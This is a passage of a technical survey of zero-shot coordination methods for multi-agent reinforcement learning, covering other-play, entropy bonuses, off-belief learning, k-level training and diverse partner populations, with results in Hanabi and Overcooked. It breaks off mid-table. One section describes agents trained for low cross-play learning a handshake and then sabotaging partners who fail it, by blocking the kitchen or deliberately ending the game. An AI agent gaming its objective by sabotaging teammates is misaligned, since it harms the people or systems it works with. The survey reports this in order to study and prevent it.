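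In Hanabi, each of five independent programs trained six self-play agents and froze them. For each of 64 swaps of two actions, it then trained a network to transform the observations so that the frozen agents would still score well. It kept the 11 best transformations and used them for other-play. The base algorithm was independent PPO.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
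| Other-play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The 11 learned transformations did far better than the complete list of true symmetries, which suggests that most of the clashes between these agents did not come from treating particular colours differently. Averaging over colour permutations after training, as in the equivariant networks, barely helped the ordinary self-play agents, whose median cross-play score stayed below 0.2.

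The results in OvercookedV2 are much less encouraging. In one kitchen, the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between them shrank mainly because the agents became worse at the task.

Learned symmetries don't solve the two-stage lever game either, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". With three levers the difficulty disappears, as it does in Goyal and Janssen's puzzle, because players can repeat their choice after a match and both take the unused lever after a mismatch. Both ordinary and learned symmetries lead to this solution. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, its expected return over two rounds is $\frac{1}{3} \times 2 + \frac{2}{3} \times 1 = \frac{4}{3}$.

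### High entropy and greedification

Forkel and colleagues use a large entropy bonus and no symmetries. Their game has three actions. Matching on either of the first two scores 2, a clash between them scores −2, and the third always scores 1. A large enough bonus stops a chance lead for one of the first two actions from growing.

With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, training comes to rest where the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is its expected reward. Suppose both players choose each of the first two actions with probability $p$. Each of these is then worth $1 - 2p$, and the third is worth 1. If the partner comes to favour the first action over the second by a small margin $d$, the first becomes worth $4d$ more than the second, and the player's own margin becomes about $4pd/\alpha$. The lead therefore shrinks if $\alpha > 4p$ and grows if $\alpha < 4p$.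 At the boundary $p = \alpha/4$, so

$$\frac{p}{1 - 2p} = e^{-2p/\alpha} = e^{-1/2},$$

which gives $p \approx 0.27$ and $\alpha \approx 1.1$. This fits the experiments, where agents stopped breaking the symmetry at some weight between 1.0 and 1.2.

Just above the threshold, an agent takes the safe third action only about 45% of the time. After training, it must therefore switch to always taking its most likely action, which Forkel and colleagues call greedification.

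Their theorem says that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Training follows the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \mathrm{Ent}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ measures how random the choice of action is. Above the threshold, this expression is zero at exactly one policy, every starting point leads there, and the policy is equivariant. The last part follows from the first. A relabelled version of a resting point must also be a resting point, so if there is only one, relabelling can't change it. The theorem assumes a separate table entry for every history and infinitely small, exact training steps. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now only conjecture it.

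The form of the bonus matters too. Some algorithms also reward agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. If players who earn 2 in the three-action game go on to a second round with ten harmless options, a larger bonus of this kind makes the first two actions more attractive and so encourages symmetry breaking.

The effect was still very large in Hanabi, where none of the theorem's assumptions hold. The higher weight in the table is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

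| Players | Self-play, weight 0.01 | Cross-play, weight 0.01 | Self-play, higher weight | Cross-play, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best inter-seed cross-play score for two players was 24.30, from a more specialised method. Two-player agents trained with different weights were also almost perfectly compatible if the weights were high and close together. This matters for designers who may share an idea but not exact parameters. However, all these scores come from agents of the same general kind, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do with people.

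Forkel and colleagues also describe games in which the method fails. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can send Bob one of two free signals, give up points to show him the pet, or end the game for 1 point. They earn 10 points if Bob guesses the pet correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. The free signals need a prior agreement, so strangers should show the pet. When Alice must give up 3 points to show it, a suitable bonus leads agents to do this, and they earn 7. When she must give up 8, strangers could still earn 2. But any bonus large enough to prevent private codes also makes Bob's guesses too unreliable to justify giving up 8 points, so Alice ends the game and they get 1.

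Another counterexample is a game in which matching on either of two actions scores 3 and matching on a third scores 2. High entropy keeps the first two equally likely but more likely than the third. After greedification, players pick between the first two and score 1.5 on average, although they could score 2 by both choosing the third. The ten-lever game has the same structure. When the partner's choices are nearly random, a 1-point lever is worth slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so a greedified agent would choose among the nine 1-point levers and score about 0.11. The method stops agents from breaking symmetries, but it doesn't train them to look for the action that has no symmetric equivalent.

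### A shared signal from joint attention

Some situations have no odd one out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to deliberate and then choose privately. The training program shuffles the cards' colours and positions separately for each player, so other-play agents have nothing to coordinate on. They match at the chance rate of one in five, even with their training partners.

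People in this position might watch each other's eyes. Benintendi and colleagues' method, called MATE, gives agents something similar. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it puts on each part of the image. At every step the agent also receives its partner's previous map, translated into its own view. An extra training term rewards it for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next:

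$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2T} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \sum_{e} q_t^j(e) \log p_t^i(e).$$

Here $p_t^i(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$, and $q_t^j(e)$ is larger the sooner partner $j$ will focus on that object. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ while other-play continues to relabel the cards. Agents from separate runs learned to converge on one card and matched 82% of the time.

The comparison with other-play is uneven because its agents had no channel between them in this game. The tests with parts of MATE removed are more informative. Agents that could see each other's attention but lacked the extra training term stayed at chance. Agents trained without other-play matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with others. A channel alone is therefore not enough, because agents may never learn to use it or may use it for another private code.

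In a task where two agents must collect apples together, MATE also had the best cross-play score, 0.446 against 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, the cross-play scores were 104 for self-play, 117 for other-play, 125 for high entropy and 132 for MATE. The standard errors of the other three methods are between 11 and 18, so MATE's lead in the kitchen is uncertain.

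Gessler and colleagues had earlier reported only 47 for other-play in that kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues trace the improvement to images centred on the agent. With the older images, agents formed conventions tied to fixed places in the kitchen, and swapping the ingredients' labels did not prevent these conventions. So even designers who think they know a game's symmetries may leave some out.

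MATE needs a program that detects the relevant objects during training, and nobody has yet tested MATE with people. It also requires each agent to read its partner's attention map. Separate firms would have to agree on a format for these maps before their agents could use them, which is more prior agreement than the original zero-shot problem allows.

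## Off-belief learning and levels of reasoning about signals

One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", even with the colours relabelled. A code like this works only if the partner infers more from the hint than its literal content. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) therefore control what an agent may infer from its partner's actions.

### The cat-and-dog game

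Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob can't see it. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, but she and Bob have never agreed on what the light means. She can also pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or stop the game for a sure 1 point. If she doesn't stop, Bob can guess the pet, which earns them 10 points if he is right and costs them 10 if he is wrong, or he can stop for 0.5. (Forkel and colleagues' version, mentioned earlier, has other payoffs.)

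A pair with an agreed code earns 10. Suppose Alice uses the light with a stranger, Bob, who interprets it as she intends with probability $p$ and the opposite way otherwise. The light then yields $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average, while showing the pet yields $10 - 5 = 5$. The light is better only if $p$ is above 3/4. If the strangers have no information about how the other uses the light, $p$ is 1/2, so the light yields an average of 0 if Bob guesses and 0.5 if he stops. Showing the pet is then their best option, although it earns only half as much as a code.

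Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, and all ten learned to use the light. In cross-play, about half the pairings earned 10 and the rest lost 10. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* describes a similar game with coloured cards and suggests that people would pay to show a stranger the card. That seems likely, unless one meaning of the free signal is as obvious to both players as heads was to Schelling's respondents.

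### One assumption about the past, another about the future

Off-belief learning starts with a fixed reference policy $\rho$, usually one that chooses among the legal actions at random. On every turn, the agent interprets past actions as if $\rho$ had chosen them, but assumes that from now on everyone will follow $\pi$, the policy it is learning.

Suppose Bob sees the light on. A random Alice turns it on equally often for cats and dogs, so

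$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{\frac12\,\rho(\text{on} \mid \text{cat})}{\frac12\,\rho(\text{on} \mid \text{cat}) + \frac12\,\rho(\text{on} \mid \text{dog})} = \frac12.$$

Bob therefore stops for 0.5. If he sees the pet itself, he knows what it is whatever policy Alice followed, and he guesses correctly. Alice expects Bob to behave like this, so she shows him the pet, which is worth 5, instead of stopping for 1 or using the light for 0.5.

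In general, let $h$ be a full history of the game, including whatever is hidden from agent $i$, and let $\tau_i$ be what agent $i$ has seen and done. The agent's belief is

$$B_\rho(h \mid \tau_i) = \frac{P(h \mid \rho)}{\sum_{h'} P(h' \mid \rho)},$$

where the sum runs over all histories $h'$ that fit $\tau_i$. If $\rho$ ignores private information, its action probabilities are the same in every term and cancel. The agent is left with grounded beliefs, which rest only on what the rules reveal. The value of action $a$ is

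$$Q(a \mid \tau_i) = \sum_h B_\rho(h \mid \tau_i)\,\Big(R(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(h_a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the current state in $h$, $h_a$ is the history after action $a$, and $V^\pi$ is the reward still to come if everyone follows $\pi$. The agent then chooses

$$\pi(a \mid \tau_i) = \frac{e^{Q(a \mid \tau_i)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a' \mid \tau_i)/\kappa}}.$$

The smaller the temperature $\kappa$, the more reliably it takes the best action.

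Treating the past and future separately also works in the version of the game where showing the pet loses 8 points, whereas a large entropy bonus fails there. With a low temperature, Alice can rely on Bob to name a pet he has seen, so she shows it and they score 2 points.

### Why there is only one solution

Hu and colleagues prove that each choice of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ leads to exactly one policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, $Q$ depends only on the rewards and on $B_\rho$, which are both fixed, so $\pi$ is also fixed. That determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. The argument doesn't work for self-play, where an agent's beliefs depend on its partner's earlier behaviour, which is still changing. Designers who agree on $\rho$ and $\kappa$ will in principle compute the same policy, so their agents score as well in cross-play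 as in self-play.

The uniqueness proof requires players to take turns. If they move at the same time in a single-step game, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an order and hiding the earlier move from the later player. This makes the policy unique again, but it can perform poorly.

In the ten-lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. Pulling a 1-point lever would then earn an average of 0.1 points, and pulling the 0.9-point lever would earn 0.09, so at a low temperature the second player would choose among the nine 1-point levers. The first player would expect this and do the same. They would earn about 0.11 points on average, whereas other-play earns 0.9.

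### Imagined hands

In Hanabi, calculating the exact beliefs takes too much computation, so a neural network approximates them. Using many games played by the random policy, the network learns to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen.

The agent then trains in games with copies of itself. Each time it chooses an action, the training program draws a possible hand from the belief network and substitutes it for the real one. In this imagined game, the program carries out the action and lets the partner reply with its current policy. The training target for the action is

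$$G = r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid \tau'_{t+2}),$$

where the first two terms are the rewards for the two imagined moves and the third is the agent's estimate of what it can still earn from its next turn. Hu and colleagues call this a fictitious transition. The real game carries on with the real hand.

Suppose one copy starts to hint red only when its partner's newest card is playable. In ordinary self-play, this habit could become a code. In off-belief learning, the imagined hands fit the literal content of the hint, but their newest card is no more likely to be playable than after a random hint, so the code brings no extra reward. Giving ordinary agents the grounded beliefs as an additional input would not prevent such codes, because the agents could still learn them from the real hands.

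### What each level learns in Hanabi

With a random $\rho$, the method produces a level-1 agent, which uses no conventions. Level 2 takes level 1 as its reference policy, level 3 takes level 2, and so on.

Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about another 28%, they knew only the rank, but the card was safe to play whatever its possible colour. They averaged 20.92 points out of 25, so a team can do well in Hanabi using only literal information and good planning.

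Level-1 hints still follow a pattern. To point out a useful card, the agent first names its colour or its rank, whichever makes it more likely, given public information, that the partner has a playable card. The next level's belief network learns this pattern, and level-2 agents draw conclusions from it. They also infer that a partner who passes up a good-looking move probably knows a reason not to make it. Higher levels add further inferences of this kind. Conventions return in an order that depends on the game and the reference policy, not on chance events early in training.

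In the cat-and-dog game, further levels of reasoning should change nothing. A level-1 Alice has no reason to use the light more for one pet than for the other, so a level-2 Bob learns nothing about the pet from it. But the trained agents began to diverge at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely came up in training, where small errors grew from one level to the next.

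To test the Hanabi agents with other partners, the researchers trained three more bots. Rank Bot, trained with other-play, mostly hints ranks, while Color Bot mostly hints colours. Clone Bot is a human proxy bot, meaning that it stands in for a human partner. It learned from records of about 240,000 two-player games people played on the website Board Game Arena, and it scores 21.01 when paired with itself.

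| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

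Even level 1, which has no conventions, scored five points higher than other-play when paired with the human proxy. But higher levels did not help with every partner. From level 2 to level 4, scores rose with Color Bot and fell with Rank Bot, which suggests that the higher levels were moving towards a particular style of hinting. With three players, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for other-play. The best score with Clone Bot was 14.09, at level 2.

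### K-level training

Level-k models, which economists use to explain how people match each other's choices, form a simpler hierarchy. A level-1 agent learns a best response to a random partner, a level-2 agent to a level-1 partner, and so on. At each level, the agent makes the same assumption about its partner's past and future actions.

In the cat-and-dog game, a random Bob often guesses wrong even after seeing the pet, so a level-1 Alice does best to stop for 1 point. Hu and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchies, in which each level responds to a mixture of all lower ones. Their level-1 agents stopped, and the higher levels went straight to arbitrary codes. Strict k-level reasoning should do better at level 2, because a level-1 Bob already names a pet he has seen, and Alice can earn 5 by showing it. But a level-2 Bob who trains only with the level-1 Alice never gets to act, since she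 always stops. His responses to the light therefore stay arbitrary, and a level-3 Alice can use them as a code.

The researchers who developed other-play had tried k-level training in Hanabi without success. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* revived it with a small change. The usual method trains one level for 24 hours, freezes it, then starts the next. The new version trains all five levels at once, for 24 hours in total, and regularly sends each level an updated copy of the one below.

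| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| All levels at once, with an added best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

When levels are trained one at a time, each agent adapts too closely to a partner that never changes. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent from its own run, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The team lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the first partner and about 20% with the others, though the second figure varied enormously between runs. In over 90% of these failures, the agent estimated a gain from playing the fatal card and a loss from hinting or discarding. These estimates were clearly wrong, since hinting and discarding are safe, and evidently arose because the agent had reached situations it had not practised.

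When all the levels train together, each level's partner is the level below, which starts out nearly random and gradually becomes more predictable. The level above therefore sees more situations, and it finds it harder to read hidden meanings into its partner's actions because those meanings keep changing. Level-5 agents trained this way scored 23.47 with their own level-4 agents and 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs.

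The best response added in the last row trains with all the levels, mostly the top two, and is the agent tested. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports that this agent scored 16.59 when paired with Clone Bot, compared with 16.00 for off-belief learning. But *Off-Belief Learning* reports 16.76 for its level-4 agents, and the two papers trained their human proxies on different numbers of games. The methods are probably about equally good on this measure. K-level training is easier to apply because it doesn't need a belief network or imagined states.

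### Beliefs about unfamiliar histories

Off-belief learning has its own problem with unfamiliar situations. At level 1, the belief network is trained only on games played by a random player, who scores close to zero. But the agent learns to score about 20 during training, so the network has to predict hands after histories unlike any in its own training data.

In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues deliberately made this problem worse to study it, by giving teams two lives instead of three and removing the check that rejects impossible hands. The belief network then produced a possible hand at only 83% of time steps. Their remedy uses games played by the next level's policy. At each step, the program draws a hand from the belief network and lets the reference policy make the next move in the imagined game, and the network learns from the result. The network is thus trained on the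 histories it will face later, but still treats them as if the reference policy had produced them. The share of possible hands rose above 99.5%, and the level-1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

The agents can also meet unfamiliar situations when they play with a new partner. Cui and colleagues therefore had each level practise with the levels directly above and below it, and again used imagined hands so that the agent wouldn't learn its partners' codes. In ordinary three-life Hanabi, the cross-play score of standard off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With both changes, the score reached 24.30 at level 5.

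The same approach can use records of a particular partner's play. With 3,200 recorded games, the score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot. These gains are small relative to the variation between runs, but the agents caused the loss of the last life about a quarter less often. Cui and colleagues describe both procedures as heuristics that may not converge to the exact solution.

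### Costs and limits

The training program must put the game into any imagined state and continue from there. This is easy for a card game, but a team building a robot would need a simulator that can do the same for the robot's surroundings. Training level after level also takes time. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor for one six-level run, while their high-entropy method took more than 40 hours and scored slightly higher in cross-play.

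The order is reversed with human proxies. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired agents with newer bots trained on human games. The original level-4 off-belief agents scored 19.70, a later level-6 version built on PPO scored 14.92, and high-entropy agents scored 11.64. The human-like bots seem to make inferences closer to those of off-belief learning, but the details of training matter too, since the two off-belief versions scored nearly five points apart.

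Neither version could work with a partner that followed an established written code. They scored between 5 and 6 with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows conventions used by human players and scores 21.05 when paired with itself. The levels of reasoning recover conventions that follow from good play, but many human conventions are arbitrary choices that more of this reasoning would not recover.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Hanabi, where the rules make every hint true. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2026) appears to be the first paper to try off-belief learning in another large game. In Yokai, players secretly look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. They can place hint cards to show colours, but a hint may name several colours or be false, so a hint from a random player reveals nothing about the card beneath it. A correct hint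 earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, which gives level-1 agents some reason to be truthful, and level-2 agents could build on that. Even so, level-4 agents scored only 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 in cross-play, while other-play reached 4.8 in cross-play.

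## Training with a diverse population of partners

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, and off-belief learning needs a simulator that can restart a game from an imagined state. Designers can avoid both requirements by training an agent with many different partners, hoping that an unfamiliar partner will resemble one of them.

The designer first builds a set of partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, then trains one agent as a best response to an equal mixture of them. The agent is not told which partner it has, so it must either work this out from the partner's behaviour or act in a way that works well with all of them.

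### Fictitious Co-Play

The simplest version is Fictitious Co-Play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. The training program produces 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. It saves a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, before training, when the agent reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners from 32 training runs. Agents with different seeds learn different conventions, such as which side to pass on, and the earlier checkpoints stand in for less skilled partners. A new agent then trains with all 96, which stay frozen, so it has to adapt to them. In population play, an older method, all the agents learn together and drift towards one shared way of playing.

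The table shows how much the checkpoints add to the average number of soups delivered in 540 time steps of Overcooked with three held-out partner populations.

| Held-out partners | With checkpoints | Final agents only | Final agents only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy bot | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The gain with untrained partners was expected, because the agent had practised with similar ones. But deliveries with the human proxy bot also more than doubled, although the agent was trained without human data. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when there were no checkpoints. Checkpoints may help because the agent learns to make up for a partner's lack of skill, or because clumsy partners leave the kitchen in unusual states and so expose the agent to a wider range of them, but this comparison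 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Fictitious Co-Play does badly in OvercookedV2, where one cook may lack information that the other has. In the six kitchens that Chirra and colleagues list, its average cross-play scores, for agents trained with different random seeds, range from 1 to 46. Its self-play scores are also low, at 22 to 95, compared with 145 to 195 for agents trained by ordinary self-play. The agents evidently failed to learn the task well, in addition to coordinating poorly with unfamiliar partners.

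### Rewarding different behaviour

Different seeds can still lead to the same strategy. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore train the partners and their common best response, $\beta$, together, and add a bonus for variety. They maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(\beta, \pi_i) + J(\pi_i, \pi_i)\big] + J(\beta, \beta) + \alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n),$$

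where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In its basic form this is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_i)\log\frac{P(h \mid \pi_i)}{\bar{P}(h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the full history of a game and $\bar{P}(h)$ is its average probability across the population. The divergence is 0 if all the partners produce the same games, and $\log n$ if no game could come from two of them. A single different action in a long game is enough to bring the divergence to its maximum, so Lupu and colleagues add a discount factor to compare shorter stretches of play.

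The test game has ten rows and ten columns. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Rows 1 and 2 both score 1 point with column 1, while each of rows 3 to 10 scores 1 point only with the column of the same number. Narrow misses among these rows score 0.02. Self-play can settle on any of the ten pairs that score 1 point.

In a population of two, if both partners and $\beta$ use row 5 and column 5, the five returns total 5 and the bonus is 0. If one partner moves to row 7 and column 7, $\beta$ can match only one of them, and the total including the bonus is $4 + \alpha\log 2$. But if one partner uses row 1, the other uses row 2, and both use column 1, $\beta$ can match both, and the total rises to $5 + \alpha\log 2$. The bonus therefore favours the solution that also works between strangers. In 50 training runs, best responses to populations trained with the bonus scored as well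 with each other as with themselves. Without the bonus, they did little better than chance in cross-play.

This works because two of the best conventions share a column. The ten-lever game has no such overlap. The three policies' returns would total 4.5 if they all pulled the 0.9 lever and 5 if they all pulled the same 1-point lever, so the method would not choose the 0.9 lever, the one that strangers can both find.

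Lupu, Cui and colleagues report in *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (2021) that other-play agents scored 23.65 in Hanabi cross-play, and best responses to a pool of such agents scored 23.66. Adding a bonus for trajectory diversity raised the score to 24.09, so the pool helped only when its members were rewarded for differing.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses a bonus that is easier to compute. In each state $s$, it averages the partners' action probabilities and takes the entropy of the result:

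$$\mathcal{H}\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a \mid s).$$

This equals the average entropy of the individual policies plus the divergence between them in that state. With two actions, two partners who always choose opposite actions reach the maximum of $\log 2$, but so do two identical partners who choose either action with equal probability. Only the game's reward discourages choosing at random. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured several populations of eight and found that the maximum entropy population for Forced Coordination contained two nearly identical members.

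Both bonuses also count differences that don't affect a partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example in which two pairs of cooks take different routes through the kitchen but divide the work in the same way. A cook from one pair could work with a cook from the other without trouble, yet the bonuses count the pairs as diverse.

### Partners with hidden rewards

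Designers can also give each partner a private preference. Partner $k$ then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\big(R(s_t, a_t) + r_k(s_t, a_t)\big)\right],$$

where $r_k$ is an extra reward that the final agent never sees. One cook might get a bonus for fetching onions and another for carrying dishes, so a teammate has to take over different jobs. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build their partners with random rewards of this kind, which they see as a model of implicit biases.

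*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) combines the idea with trajectory diversity. It trains a separate population under each of several extra rewards, takes the best response to each population, and has these agents vote on every action. Voting seems risky in tasks with long plans, because the winning actions at successive steps may come from incompatible plans.

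Sarkar and colleagues object that someone has to specify the possible rewards, which may be impractical in a complex environment. For example, training cooks with bonuses for onions and dishes will not produce a cook whose habits are unrelated to either.

### Rewarding incompatibility

If the aim is to find partners who need different teammates, cross-play scores measure this directly. Two methods from 2023, LIPO and BRDiv, look for policies that do well with their intended partners and badly with everyone else's. In a simple version, the designer adds policies one at a time and trains each new one to maximise

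$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha \max_{k<n} J(\pi_n, \pi_k).$$

The subtracted term is the score the new policy gets when paired with the most compatible earlier policy. A new policy gains nothing by only taking a different route to the pot.

An agent can also lower its cross-play score by sabotaging the game whenever it meets an unfamiliar partner. Suppose two Overcooked agents use the same strategy and would score 240 with each other or with their own copies. If $\alpha$ is 1, the newer agent's objective is $240 - 240 = 0$. Now suppose it starts each game by putting a plate in an odd place, which loses the team one delivery worth 20 points. Its own copy picks the plate up. If the partner doesn't, the agent blocks the kitchen for the rest of the game. It then scores 220 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, so its objective rises to 220. Sabotage gives the agent a higher objective for any $\alpha$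 above 1/12.

Agents trained for low cross-play, meaning low scores with partners other than their own copies, can learn to open with a signal and sabotage the game if the partner responds wrongly. In a cooking game, for example, an agent might block the kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues call the opening signal a handshake. Self-play does not discourage the sabotage, because an agent's own copy always responds correctly and never triggers it. In Hanabi, agents trained for low cross-play deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game.

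Such a population looks diverse but may contain only one real strategy. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) point out in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that it is also hard to train with, because the new agent gets no reward until it happens to find the sequence of actions that the saboteur requires.

### Mixed-play

In Hanabi, a method called ADVERSITY removes an agent's incentive to sabotage a partner who has failed the handshake. It does so by reinterpreting hidden information, much as off-belief learning does. That isn't possible in Overcooked, where both cooks see everything. For such games, Sarkar and colleagues developed CoMeDi, which makes the sabotage risky for the agent.

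CoMeDi adds episodes of mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the program picks the players' actions from either self-play or cross-play. It then switches to pure self-play without warning, and rewards the agent only for what happens after the switch. With $\pi^*$ as the most compatible earlier policy, the new policy maximises

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

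where $J_M$ is the mixed-play score and $\beta$ is now a weight. The odd plate may still be on the counter when the agent's own copy takes over, so blocking the kitchen can cost the agent points.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move every turn, and they score by landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

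| Weight of mixed-play | Self-play | Cross-play with the first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with a hand-written partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The hand-written partner prefers to go left, but the first policy mostly goes right and scores only 0.384 with it. A weight of 0.5 produced a second policy that scored perfectly in self-play and worked much better with this partner. At a weight of 1, the second policy copied the first exactly in 24% of games.

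Mixed-play doesn't always prevent sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoMeDi agents in Cramped Room scored 220 in self-play but 2 in cross-play. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

### Rational policy gradient

Lauffer and colleagues restrict what a hostile agent may learn. If $O_i$ is the agent's objective, for example a low cross-play score, they solve

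$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner policy } \pi'.$$

The agent may be a bad match for its current partner, but it must be an ideal match for some other partner.

For example, suppose one player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D or E. They earn 1 point for A with C or B with D, earn nothing for A with D or B with C, and lose a point whenever the second player chooses E. Without the constraint, a hostile partner always chooses E, and the player learns nothing useful. The constraint rules out E because it is never a best response. If the player always chooses A, the hostile partner now chooses D, which is allowed because it is the best response to B. The player can then guarantee an average of half a point by choosing A and B equally often.

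The constraint is hard to impose directly, so each agent trains with a partner called a manipulator and tries to score well with it. The agent also practises a little with the other agents, so that it has seen their behaviour. The manipulator calculates how its own behaviour will affect the agent's next learning steps, and uses this to steer the agent towards a policy that does badly with the rest of the population. This calculation requires higher-order gradients, which take a lot of computation. After training, the designer discards the manipulators.

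In Cramped Room, agents trained this way scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen allows very little real diversity and that earlier low cross-play scores there came from sabotage. But the same approach produced a partner with which an ordinary self-play agent scored only 4.6. The self-play agent played as if both cooks would circle clockwise, but its partner went anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move. Conventions can therefore clash in this kitchen if one cook can't adapt.

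Removing irrational partners also has a drawback. Much of Fictitious Co-Play's success comes from training with half-trained partners, even though a beginner's policy is rarely a best response to anyone. Rahman and colleagues argue that training should not exclude even saboteurs, since real teammates may behave like them.

### Minimum coverage sets

Rahman and colleagues ask which training partners would be enough. They define a coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The designer then needs only one training partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set, chosen so that the policy is the best response to that partner.

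For any partner in the ten-lever game, there is a lever that is a best response, so the ten policies that each always pull one lever form a coverage set. All ten are needed, because each is the only best response to a partner who always pulls the same lever. Ten training partners are therefore enough. But if the game lasts only one pull, an agent cannot tell which of the ten it has met. Coverage is useful only if the agent has time to identify its partner, and Rahman and colleagues' agents could carry information from one episode to the next.

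Simply rewarding low cross-play can miss part of the set. In one of their games, two agents on a grid each walk to a corner and earn the following:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
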